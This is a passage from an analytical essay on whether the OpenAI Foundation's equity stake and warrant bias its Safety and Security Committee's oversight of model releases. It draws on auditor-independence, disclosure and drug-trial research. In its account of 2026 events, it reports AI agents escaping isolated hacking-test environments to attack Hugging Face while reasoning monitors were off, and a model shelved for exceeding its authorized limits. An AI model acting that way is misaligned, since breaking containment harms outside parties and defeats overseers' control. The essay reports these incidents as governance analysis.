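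This example exaggerates a little, because the extra 5% arrives all at once. OpenAI describes a warrant that pays gradually. Let V be what OpenAI is worth in 2040, K the value at which the warrant starts to pay, s the Foundation's share of the stock, and w the portion of any value above K that the warrant gives it. The Foundation then has

s·V + w·max(V − K, 0),

where the second term is zero if V is below K. If s is 26% and w is 10%, the Foundation gains or loses 26 cents for each dollar of V below K, but 36 cents for each dollar above it. A plan that spreads the possible outcomes more widely around K will thus raise the Foundation's average even if it leaves OpenAI's average unchanged.

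The next table adds a riskier gamble, in which OpenAI's share price is equally likely to rise fifteenfold or to halve. The table shows the average value of the Foundation's holdings in billions of dollars.

| Plan | Stock only | With 5% extra above tenfold | With a tenth of all value above $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain eightfold rise | 1,040 | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| Twelvefold or twofold | 910 | 1,060 | 960 |
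| Fifteenfold or half | 1,008 | 1,195 | 1,133 |

With the gradual warrant, the milder gamble is no longer worth taking, because a twelvefold rise barely exceeds the target, but the wilder gamble is still better than the steady plan. A gradual warrant therefore gives less reward for narrowly exceeding the target, but it still favours a plan with a very good best case, even if the worst case is a company worth half what it was in 2025.

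Research on executives suggests that people respond to incentives like these. In *Swinging for the Fences* (2007), Sanders and Hambrick found that companies that paid their chief executives heavily in stock options made bigger investments and had more extreme results, with more big losses than big gains. The options may not have caused all of this, since a company that already wanted to take big risks might also choose to pay its chief executive in options. The comparison with the Foundation is also imperfect, because its directors don't personally keep the gains on its equity, as chief executives do with their options.

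A better reason to doubt that the warrant will matter much is that extra money does less good as the endowment grows. The table leaves this out because it assumes that the Foundation wants the most money on average, while its directors presumably want to do the most good. If the good grows roughly with the square root of the endowment, doubling the endowment increases the good by only about 40%, and the steady plan is best in every column. A foundation would notice this, and might be quite cautious, if it thought carefully about its grants rather than mainly about the size of its endowment.

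The time scale also weakens the incentive. Few of the current directors are likely to be in office in 2040, and they can't spend the warrant on grants before then unless its undisclosed terms let them sell it. Still, if the $26.8 billion is the warrant, directors and journalists may see its value rise and fall every year in the Foundation's accounts.

A financially risky plan may pose no danger to the public. If OpenAI bet its future on a new gadget that nobody bought, only its investors and staff would be hurt. The warrant is a problem for safety when the plan with the best chance of a fifteenfold rise is also the one most likely to hurt people, which might be true of releasing a powerful model early to get ahead of competitors. The directors would then have to judge how dangerous the early release was while their foundation held an asset that pays out only if OpenAI succeeds spectacularly.

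### Whether the nonprofit got a fair price

In return for the stake and the warrant, the nonprofit gave up its claim to everything OpenAI earned above the caps on investors' returns. OpenAI cites two facts as evidence that the exchange was fair: independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board, and the board approved the terms unanimously.

That isn't very strong evidence. OpenAI does not name the advisers or report what they thought the old claim was worth. The board that approved the terms was also responsible for the company, which wanted the deal so it could raise more money. The Delaware attorney general's review is stronger evidence because she had her own advisers, but she said only that she did not object.

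The nonprofit built the laboratory that became the company, and donors paid for it. Parameter says the Foundation has its stake with "zero capital outlay", which makes the Foundation sound luckier than it was.

The value of the old claim depends mostly on how likely OpenAI was to succeed on an enormous scale. Suppose, again using invented figures, that the caps would have let investors take the first $2 trillion, and that OpenAI will end up worth either $1 trillion or $10 trillion. If it is worth $1 trillion, the old claim pays nothing and a 26% stake is worth $260 billion. If it is worth $10 trillion, the old claim pays $8 trillion, while the stake and a warrant that pays a tenth of the value above $5 trillion are together worth $3.1 trillion. The old claim is worth more on average if the chance of the $10 trillion outcome is more than about 5%.

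So anyone who takes OpenAI's ambitions seriously, including OpenAI, should suspect that the nonprofit sold too cheaply. Those who expect OpenAI to be an ordinary large technology company should think the nonprofit did well.

OpenAI's best reply is that the old claim would have become less valuable, because each new group of investors would have brought another cap to be met before the nonprofit was paid. If the caps had reached $8 trillion, the nonprofit would have received only $2 trillion from a company worth $10 trillion, which is less than its 26% stake would bring. And if investors would have insisted on conventional shares, as OpenAI claimed, the company could probably never have reached $10 trillion under the old terms. The price looks fair unless investors would eventually have accepted caps.

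No percentage would satisfy some critics. Elon Musk, who helped fund OpenAI early on, sued, alleging that Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit's mission in pursuit of profit. Brian Mittendorf, who teaches accounting at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people focus on whether the wealth will serve a charitable purpose, but that whether the product serves humanity is equally important. He also warned that tax forms are a poor guide to whether it does. The 2025 return reports the value of OpenAI's shares to the nearest $100 million, but that figure doesn't show whether OpenAI's models have done more good than harm.

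The exchange also changed which risks the nonprofit had reason to favour. Its old claim on profits above the caps was in effect one huge warrant, worth nothing if OpenAI had moderate success and a fortune if it had extreme success. By the same arithmetic as before, that claim gave the nonprofit more reason to gamble than its present holdings do. But an ordinary fall in OpenAI's valuation hardly affected the old claim, whereas if the valuation fell by a tenth now, the Foundation's holdings would lose at least $26 billion in value, more than the $25 billion it has promised to give away.

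## The power to stop a release, held by an owner

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can keep an OpenAI model off the market, but the Foundation then bears more than a fifth of whatever the delay costs OpenAI's owners. The committee predates that stake. OpenAI made it independent in September 2024 and Altman left it, according to The Verge Today's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. The nonprofit then still had its remote claim on profits above the caps.

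### What the committee can stop

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the committee require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and halt a release if necessary, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Those thresholds come from the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to launch. The committee does not have to show that anyone broke a rule to stop a release.

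The committee's power over unreleased models is less clear. It reviews safety practices in "model development and deployment", and a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group is supposed to give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Stopping a training run seems to be such an action. But OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers, so Not For Private Gain (2026) could not tell what the committee has to approve in practice. This matters because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

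Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board without a vote, and he receives the same information as its directors. This gives him no automatic right to information that executives keep from the board. He can ask for it, though, and OpenAI Group has to give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees free of charge. If the two disagree about how much access the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. In principle, the committee could have a large technical staff at the company's expense.

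The Foundation may have no full-time oversight staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any, although the Foundation had hired people to run its grants. The committee's members are part-time directors. The Foundation could afford full-time staff, since twenty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost 2% of the $1 billion in grants it promised in March.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may see the Foundation's job differently. He testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about safety research, so he may not have been thinking of the committee, but his answer was still odd because the charity he chairs can veto releases.

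OpenAI Group's shareholders cannot remove Kolter, because their power to remove directors covers only the company's board. The rest of the Foundation's board probably can remove him, since boards normally choose the members of their own committees and the California Attorney General's agreement restricts only the choice of chair, who must not be a director of OpenAI Group. But under the agreement, the committee keeps its authority to halt releases, the Foundation must warn California before materially changing that authority, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

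A director who stopped a release would be fairly safe from angry investors, but would depend on colleagues, most of whom also sit on the board of the company that planned the release.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that even the agreement is permanent. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), he says that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a good price, OpenAI might go back to the attorneys general and ask them to modify it.

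### What directors may consider

OpenAI Group's charter, the founding document it filed in Delaware, requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also covers decisions by the Safety and Security Committee. Delaware law allows a charter to restrict directors' discretion.

It is unclear how many decisions the rule covers. Lobbying appears to fall outside it. OpenAI has not published a definition of a safety or security issue, so a launch date or the budget for monitoring could count as a safety issue or as ordinary business, depending on who classifies it. Not For Private Gain also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The rule binds directors, but employees, many of whom own shares, make most of the daily decisions about how to test a model.

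Even where the rule applies, nobody can check what a director is thinking. In 2025 Not For Private Gain suggested that the attorneys general require the committee to record its reasons when it makes each important decision. This would make it harder to invent good reasons afterwards, but it wouldn't catch a director who honestly believes that a profitable release is good for the world.

It is less clear whether the Foundation's grants count as part of the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. If money from OpenAI's shares pays for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, that looks very much like AGI benefiting humanity. A committee member could then argue that delaying a release harms the mission by shrinking the grants.

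The better reading of the rule is probably that the grants don't count. The Foundation is a stockholder, so its gain from a higher share price is a stockholder's financial interest, which the rule explicitly excludes. If promising to spend the money well were enough to make that interest count, the rule would exempt the one stockholder that runs the committee.

But this reading excludes only the grants. A director could still argue that OpenAI's growth serves the mission. OpenAI says its structure ensures that "the company's mission and commercial success advance together". A director who believes this can fully obey the mission-only rule and still care a great deal about commercial success.

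The Foundation's directors also make decisions outside the committee, such as who sits on it and whether to remove someone from OpenAI Group's board. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, they owe duties to the Foundation as well as to the mission, and a charity's directors ordinarily have to look after its assets. The mission-only rule is in the company's charter and does not clearly cover these decisions. Directors might therefore be free to consider the endowment when choosing the committee's members, even if they can't consider it when voting on a release.

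Some critics worry more about the wording of the mission. Gioino reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofits quoted by Fortune (2026), took the changes as an explicit signal that OpenAI ranks its profits above the safety of its products. Fried thinks the deletion matters little, because the attorneys general require the Foundation to attend to safety anyway. He is probably right about the veto, which doesn't depend on that word, but dropping the word makes it slightly easier to argue that growth is the mission.

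### Two boards with mostly the same people

In July 2026 the heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined the seven directors who already sat on both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected the appointments with OpenAI's plans for a stock-market listing. That is a more natural explanation than a search for AI safety expertise.

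OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings hear about new products and early problems, while a wholly separate board would know mainly what managers chose to tell it.

The Foundation's main power is to appoint and remove the company's directors, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and so hold that power over themselves. Not For Private Gain pointed out that if these directors are loyal above all to the company, the power will do nothing for the mission and will mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The attorneys general required directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

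OpenAI also promised to reduce the overlap between the two boards within a year of closing, by 28 October 2026, but the promise has three slightly different versions. The Delaware Department of Justice required that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, have no seat on the company's board. California required that at least one "current" director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI's website said that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board.

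According to Not For Private Gain, nobody had in early September. Around 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and its Safety and Security Committee, but gave him only an observer's seat at the company.

Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's version of the requirement. It also satisfies California's if "current" means current at the deadline. If "current" means already a director in October 2025, one of the existing directors had to leave the company's board, and none is known to have done so. Unless someone has left, the Foundation now has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board.

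A newcomer was probably the better choice for the committee, because an existing director who gave up one seat would have brought no new knowledge. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, while at OpenAI and later worked on AI standards for the American government. He also does not seem to be there to reassure investors. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices.

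### The directors' other interests

Before Christiano arrived, the Foundation had ten directors. Not For Private Gain listed six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

| Director | Outside interest |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences |
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
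| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |

These ties differ from the Foundation's conflict of interest, and some of them look weak. A bank that buys OpenAI's services wants them to be cheap and reliable, and gains nothing from a higher share price. Its chief executive might be stricter than average about a model that could leak customers' data. Taylor and D'Angelo have more reason to want new models quickly, because their companies build products on them. Altman and Ogunlesi have investments that could benefit if OpenAI or the industry keeps expanding.

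OpenAI describes Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi as independent directors. Under the agreement with California, independent directors must make up a majority of the company's board, but the board itself judges whether a director's outside interests are a problem. Not For Private Gain reports no response from the six directors. They may have good answers, for example that they leave the room when the board discusses their own companies, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

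### What happened when the board used its power in 2023

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit tried to do so in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but he was reinstated within days, which tends to support Weissman's view.

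Fortune (2023) reported that the board alleged Altman had not been "consistently candid" but gave no details. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, did not know about the meeting beforehand. The other directors then removed him from the board, and he quit the company.

Safety was apparently part of the dispute. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, reportedly thought Altman was bringing technology to market too fast. Sutskever later testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Helen Toner, another director at the time, was among the former insiders who told the court in 2026 that they had raised concerns about safety processes, Courthouse News reported.

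More than 700 of roughly 750 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The dismissal had cast doubt on investors' plan to buy shares from employees. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, pushed to rehire Altman and Brockman, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch. Sutskever changed his mind and backed Altman, who returned after five days.

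OpenAI's investors had no say in who sat on the board. The board backed down because the staff could move to Microsoft and take with them most of what the board was supposed to oversee.

The board did not give way to protect a large endowment. If the nonprofit's direct holding was about 2%, it was worth less than $2 billion at the valuations of the time. The episode is therefore poor evidence that shares distort a charity's judgement, since the board backed down when the nonprofit held so few. But a similar revolt now would threaten stock worth more than a hundred times as much, which would give the directors a second reason to back down. The committee might easily delay a model for a month without provoking a revolt, since this would annoy employees much less than the loss of a popular chief executive. It would find it harder to impose a halt that postponed the stock-market listing, and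 with it the employees' chance to sell their shares.

Fried draws a different lesson from 2023, that the directors had too much freedom. He told Gioino that they put investors at risk and achieved "the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed and the directors who cared about safety left. (D'Angelo, who was on the board that dismissed Altman, is still a director.) Fried thinks today's directors are hardly more constrained. He doesn't expect them to do "anything crazy" soon, but he worries about their successors decades from now.

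Fried fears that the directors will do too much with their powers, while Not For Private Gain warns that they may do too little. Both could be right, because the legal power to stop a release is broad, but directors who use it against the wishes of the whole company may lose.

### The delays and pauses of 2026

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay a model at least twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but had no details of when or why the committee had acted, so some or all of the delays may predate the Foundation's large stake.

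Two delays are hard to interpret without knowing how many releases the committee reviewed. Suppose it reviewed 20, and that a strict committee would delay any given release with a probability of 20%. The chance of seeing exactly two delays would then be

190 × 0.2² × 0.8¹⁸ ≈ 14%,

where 190 is the number of ways to pick two releases out of 20. For a lax committee that delays 5% of releases, the same calculation gives 19%. The record would fit the lax committee slightly better, but not by enough to change anyone's mind. For a rubber stamp that delays only 1%, the chance is under 2%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that Kolter's testimony is decent evidence against the worst suspicion about the committee, and almost no evidence about whether it is as strict as it should be.

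A lack of pushback from the company is ambiguous too. The company may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that did the company little harm. And if executives know the committee will refuse a model, they may never submit it, in which case a very effective veto would leave little evidence.

OpenAI's worst known safety failure of 2026 happened in July, during a test of how well some of its models could hack, and didn't involve a release. AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages took part in the attack.

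According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had several chances to prevent the attack. In May, one team noticed agents communicating with each other but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server, then resumed the tests three days after the crash. OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' reasoning was not running on these tests. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

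It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, the Foundation's shares could not have biased the committee's judgement of them, and a committee with no financial interest would have missed the problem too. OpenAI has since said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

In August OpenAI paused many training runs and tests of its next model, Astra, until they met stricter security requirements. It had concluded that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October and had not reliably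 stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

Nothing public shows who made these decisions. The committee may have ordered them, approved them or heard about them afterwards. Shelving a model that exceeds its authority is the committee's job, but executives could have decided on their own, perhaps because they expected the committee to refuse to allow a release.

Even if the committee ordered every pause, that would not prove it puts safety ahead of the endowment. OpenAI's models had just attacked another company, and OpenAI was preparing to sell its shares to the public. Another attack could have brought lawsuits and new regulation and ruined the listing, so an owner who cared only about money might well have paused too.

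A better test is a release that promises large profits while strangers bear most of the risk. Astra's release may have been one, since a cyberattack can harm people who aren't OpenAI's customers. According to Not For Private Gain, the Preparedness Framework called for OpenAI to stop developing a model that reached the critical level, and set out no safeguards that would allow it to continue. OpenAI drew up new safeguards, promised to update the framework, and began releasing Astra in early September.

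According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, the committee has the final say on such releases, so it presumably either approved Astra or chose not to stop it. It may have examined the new safeguards and rightly found them good enough. TechCrunch asked OpenAI what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the summer's incidents, but OpenAI did not reply.

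## Evidence that an overseer's judgement follows its income

OpenAI's record since October 2025 is too short and too secret to show whether the Foundation's shares have changed its decisions. Other overseers have depended for much longer on the companies they check, and economists and psychologists have run experiments on some of them. The best of these experiments was in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors.

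### Who pays the pollution auditor

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. An auditor visited each factory three times a year, measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. The scheme had safeguards on paper, including a rule that no auditor could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences.

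Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system on about half of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 factories at random, left the other 240 under the old system, and ran the experiment for two years. For the 233 factories, they made four changes:

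- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool.
- They sent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings were close to the engineers'.

Near the end, the engineers also made surprise visits to some factories still under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

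About 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit under the old system, compared with about 5% under the new one. The old system did especially badly on airborne particles such as soot, for which auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit but the engineers found that 59% did.

The auditors favoured particle readings just below the limit, which were low enough for the factory to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The table shows how many readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

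| Who took the reading | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Random auditor, paid from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers | 19% | 14% |

So the auditors became much more honest, but some of them were probably still making up numbers.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11, but Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

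Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the pool paid them. The difference between the systems was therefore not simply due to more honest auditors working under the new one.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced several changes together, including higher fees. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one could cost around 40,000, so auditors had probably been skipping some measurements. The pool paid 45,000. The bonuses for accuracy also seem to have mattered, because reported pollution jumped when they began, though the researchers did not randomize when the bonuses started.

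The changes may also have worked only in combination. Paying auditors from a pool would achieve little if factories could still pick the most lenient one, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the work. The Gujarat experiment is therefore strong evidence that auditors tell the truth more often when they don't depend on their clients and somebody checks their work, but weaker evidence that ending the dependence would be enough.

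Gujarat eventually changed its scheme in response to the experiment, according to Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's new national rules follow the experiment only in part. They provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, but companies can also hire their own, and the rules leave payment to later guidelines.

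### Honest people with biased estimates

Many of the Gujarat auditors were inventing data. The OpenAI Foundation's directors are unlikely to do anything so crude. They are more likely to misjudge a risk honestly, and laboratory experiments are better evidence on that kind of error.

Moore and colleagues gave 139 professional auditors five accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Half of the auditors imagined that the company under review had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The participants seemed to believe their own biased assessments.

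That difference is modest, and when the auditors gave their own valuations, the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance. But the auditors had no real client and no fee to lose. They also had unusual reasons to be careful, because all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after the Enron scandal, and before they began they signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

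The cases were deliberately borderline, so they are a fair comparison for the Foundation, whose shares should affect its judgement only in close cases. An overseer with the same bias would approve about one extra borderline case in twelve.

In a second experiment, 112 people who were not professional auditors worked in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had chosen. The sellers' agents' estimates averaged $17.6 million, and the buyers' agents' averaged $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was more than $4 million below the experts' figure.

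The agents' pay made surprisingly little difference to their private estimates. Some earned a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. The differences between these groups were not statistically significant, but there were only 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the agents on a flat fee were biased too, although they gained nothing by favouring their clients. In a third experiment every agent earned a flat fee, and the sellers' agents still gave much higher estimates than the buyers' agents.

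Giving the money away doesn't necessarily protect the Foundation's directors from bias, because people can become biased merely by taking a side, without any prospect of private gain. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the gradual form of this bias "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals often don't notice how compromised they have become.

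But the same result weakens the case against the shares in particular. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would be affiliated with the company even if the Foundation owned no shares in it. If affiliation causes most of the bias, selling every share would leave much of it in place.

Some evidence suggests that the amount of money also matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This wasn't an experiment, but it concerns real firms with large sums to lose, unlike students and volunteers earning $9 for an afternoon.

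### Why it may not help to admit the conflict

The OpenAI Foundation is well known to own a large part of OpenAI. People can therefore be sceptical of its assurances, which one might hope would make the conflict of interest less harmful.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this hope with jars of coins. Some participants guessed how much money was in each jar, with advice from others, and earned more if they were accurate. According to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, 146 students took part, and each of the six jars held between $10.01 and $27.06. The advisers could pick up the jars and study them for as long as they liked, so their advice was useful. But some advisers earned more when the guesses were high, and only some of the guessers knew this.

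When the guessers knew about the conflict, the advisers exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough. Cain's later dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers expect people to discount what they say, so they exaggerate more to compensate. They also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found further support for both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

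Disclosure does not always backfire. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the same kind of coin-jar task but gave the advisers reputations to protect. They also concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, but they thought it might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. The Foundation has no competitors, because no other charity has a veto over OpenAI's models.

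The first reason for exaggerating probably applies only weakly to the Foundation, since its main power is to make decisions and it doesn't need anyone to follow its advice. The second could apply quite well, because a director might feel that the public has always known about the shares and that the attorneys general accepted them.

Disclosure also helps the public less than it helped the students. A student who distrusted an adviser could ignore the advice, but people have no similar way to avoid the effects of a dangerous model after its release. Knowing about the shares mainly helps officials and journalists who can press the Foundation for its reasons.

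### Drug companies and the trials they pay for

Medicine has by far the most data on whether money affects judgement. A 2017 review by the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, combined 75 studies that compared trials with and without industry funding. It covered more than 8,000 trials and agreed with earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes one of those earlier reviews, which covered 48 papers and found that industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report that a treatment worked, less likely to find harms and more likely to reach a favourable conclusion.

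*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded only by companies (92%), compared with 85 of the 106 that companies funded jointly with others (80%).

Some comparisons find no clear effect. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* examined 67 trials of bacteria and fibres added to infant formula, and found no significant link between a trial's funding and its conclusion. Of the 40 trials with industry funding, 80% had a positive conclusion, compared with 64% of the 11 that declared other funding. The difference is in the usual direction, but 11 trials are too few to draw much of a conclusion from.

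The Gujarat researchers used random assignment, but nobody assigned these trials their funding at random. Companies may be good at choosing which drugs to test, in which case their trials would succeed more often even if everyone involved were impartial.

Some sponsors also help with the trials they fund. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials that compared a statin with another drug. Of these, 95 declared industry funding, but only 20 of the 95 described the sponsor's role. In 19 of those 20, the sponsor had helped, for example by supplying the drug, analysing the data or writing the paper. Some of the bias may therefore enter before an independent researcher has anything to judge.

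The Foundation faces a similar problem with the OpenAI employees who test the company's models. If their optimism affects which tests they run or how they describe the results, it will affect the information the Safety and Security Committee receives, whether or not the Foundation has a stake in OpenAI.

### AI evaluators who work for developers

Nobody seems to have run anything like the Gujarat experiment on the outside experts who test AI models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, say that developers currently choose and pay their own evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient if they want repeat business. Their main evidence is what happened to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They propose that AI companies pay compulsory fees into a fund,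 and that an independent administrator choose the evaluators and pay them. (All four authors belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they may have an interest in the matter too.)

Researchers could probably test whether income affects the judgement of AI companies' auditors with an experiment similar to the one Duflo and colleagues ran in Gujarat. Illinois will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. If some developers chose their auditors and others had auditors assigned to them, researchers could compare the two groups' reports.

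Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as fees. Developers decide who gets access to their models, and researchers who probe them uninvited risk losing it, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). The Foundation is better placed in this respect than almost any outside evaluator, because OpenAI Group has to give it access for free.

A foundation funded by equity in the company it oversees does less well by the standards now proposed for evaluators' finances. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators working inside AI companies avoid payments that depend on the outcome. A stake that rises in value when a release goes well is roughly that kind of payment. However, disinterested experts may be hard to find because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes, many of the people who understand the most advanced models own shares in the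 companies that make them.

### How far this applies to a foundation with shares

The Gujarat auditors, the accountants with imaginary clients and the drug researchers all worked for somebody who could hire someone else next time, but OpenAI Group can't replace the Foundation. This is probably the biggest weakness in the comparison, because the chance to shop around for a lenient auditor was central to what went wrong in Gujarat. Strict auditors there would have lost work to lax ones, who would over time have taken over the market. The Foundation faces no such competition, although an unusually strict director could still lose the support of colleagues.

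An auditor's fee also rewards leniency more directly than shares do. A factory owner wants a clean report even if the factory's smoke is poisoning the neighbours, and the auditor doesn't pay for their treatment. The Foundation's shares at least give it a reason to be strict about accidents that would cost OpenAI money, which the Gujarat auditors mostly lacked.

On the other hand, those auditors had many clients. A team could audit up to 15 factories a year, so losing one might reduce its work by about 7%. The Foundation oversees one company, and almost everything it hopes to give away depends on that company.

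The Foundation gives its gains away, which should rule out the simplest kind of corruption, lying for money. This probably does little to prevent honest bias, since the agents on flat fees were biased despite having nothing to gain. A good cause might even make the bias harder to notice, as the Institute of Medicine suggested.

It would therefore be surprising if the Foundation's judgement did not favour OpenAI at all in close cases. We can't infer from the experiments how strong this bias would be, or how much of it would come from the shares rather than from sitting on the company's board.

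The Gujarat auditors also improved while engineers were checking their readings. An engineer can check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can check the Foundation's estimate of a rare disaster that way.

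## Why foundations keep the shares that made them rich

The OpenAI Foundation would have less reason to go easy on OpenAI if it held small stakes in many companies instead of a large stake in OpenAI. The Ford Foundation and the Wellcome Trust eventually sold the shares that had made them rich, but many foundations never do, some because they were told to keep them and others because they are nervous about selling.

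### The reasons for holding

Some foundations must keep the company because their founder told them to. Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* gives the examples of Denmark's Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the brewer, and Germany's Carl Zeiss Stiftung, whose charters require them to run particular businesses as well as do charitable work. Most foundations that control a company could sell it, though some would need permission from a regulator or a court. The OpenAI Foundation has no founder's instruction to keep its stock, since it got the stock by giving up its old claim on profits.

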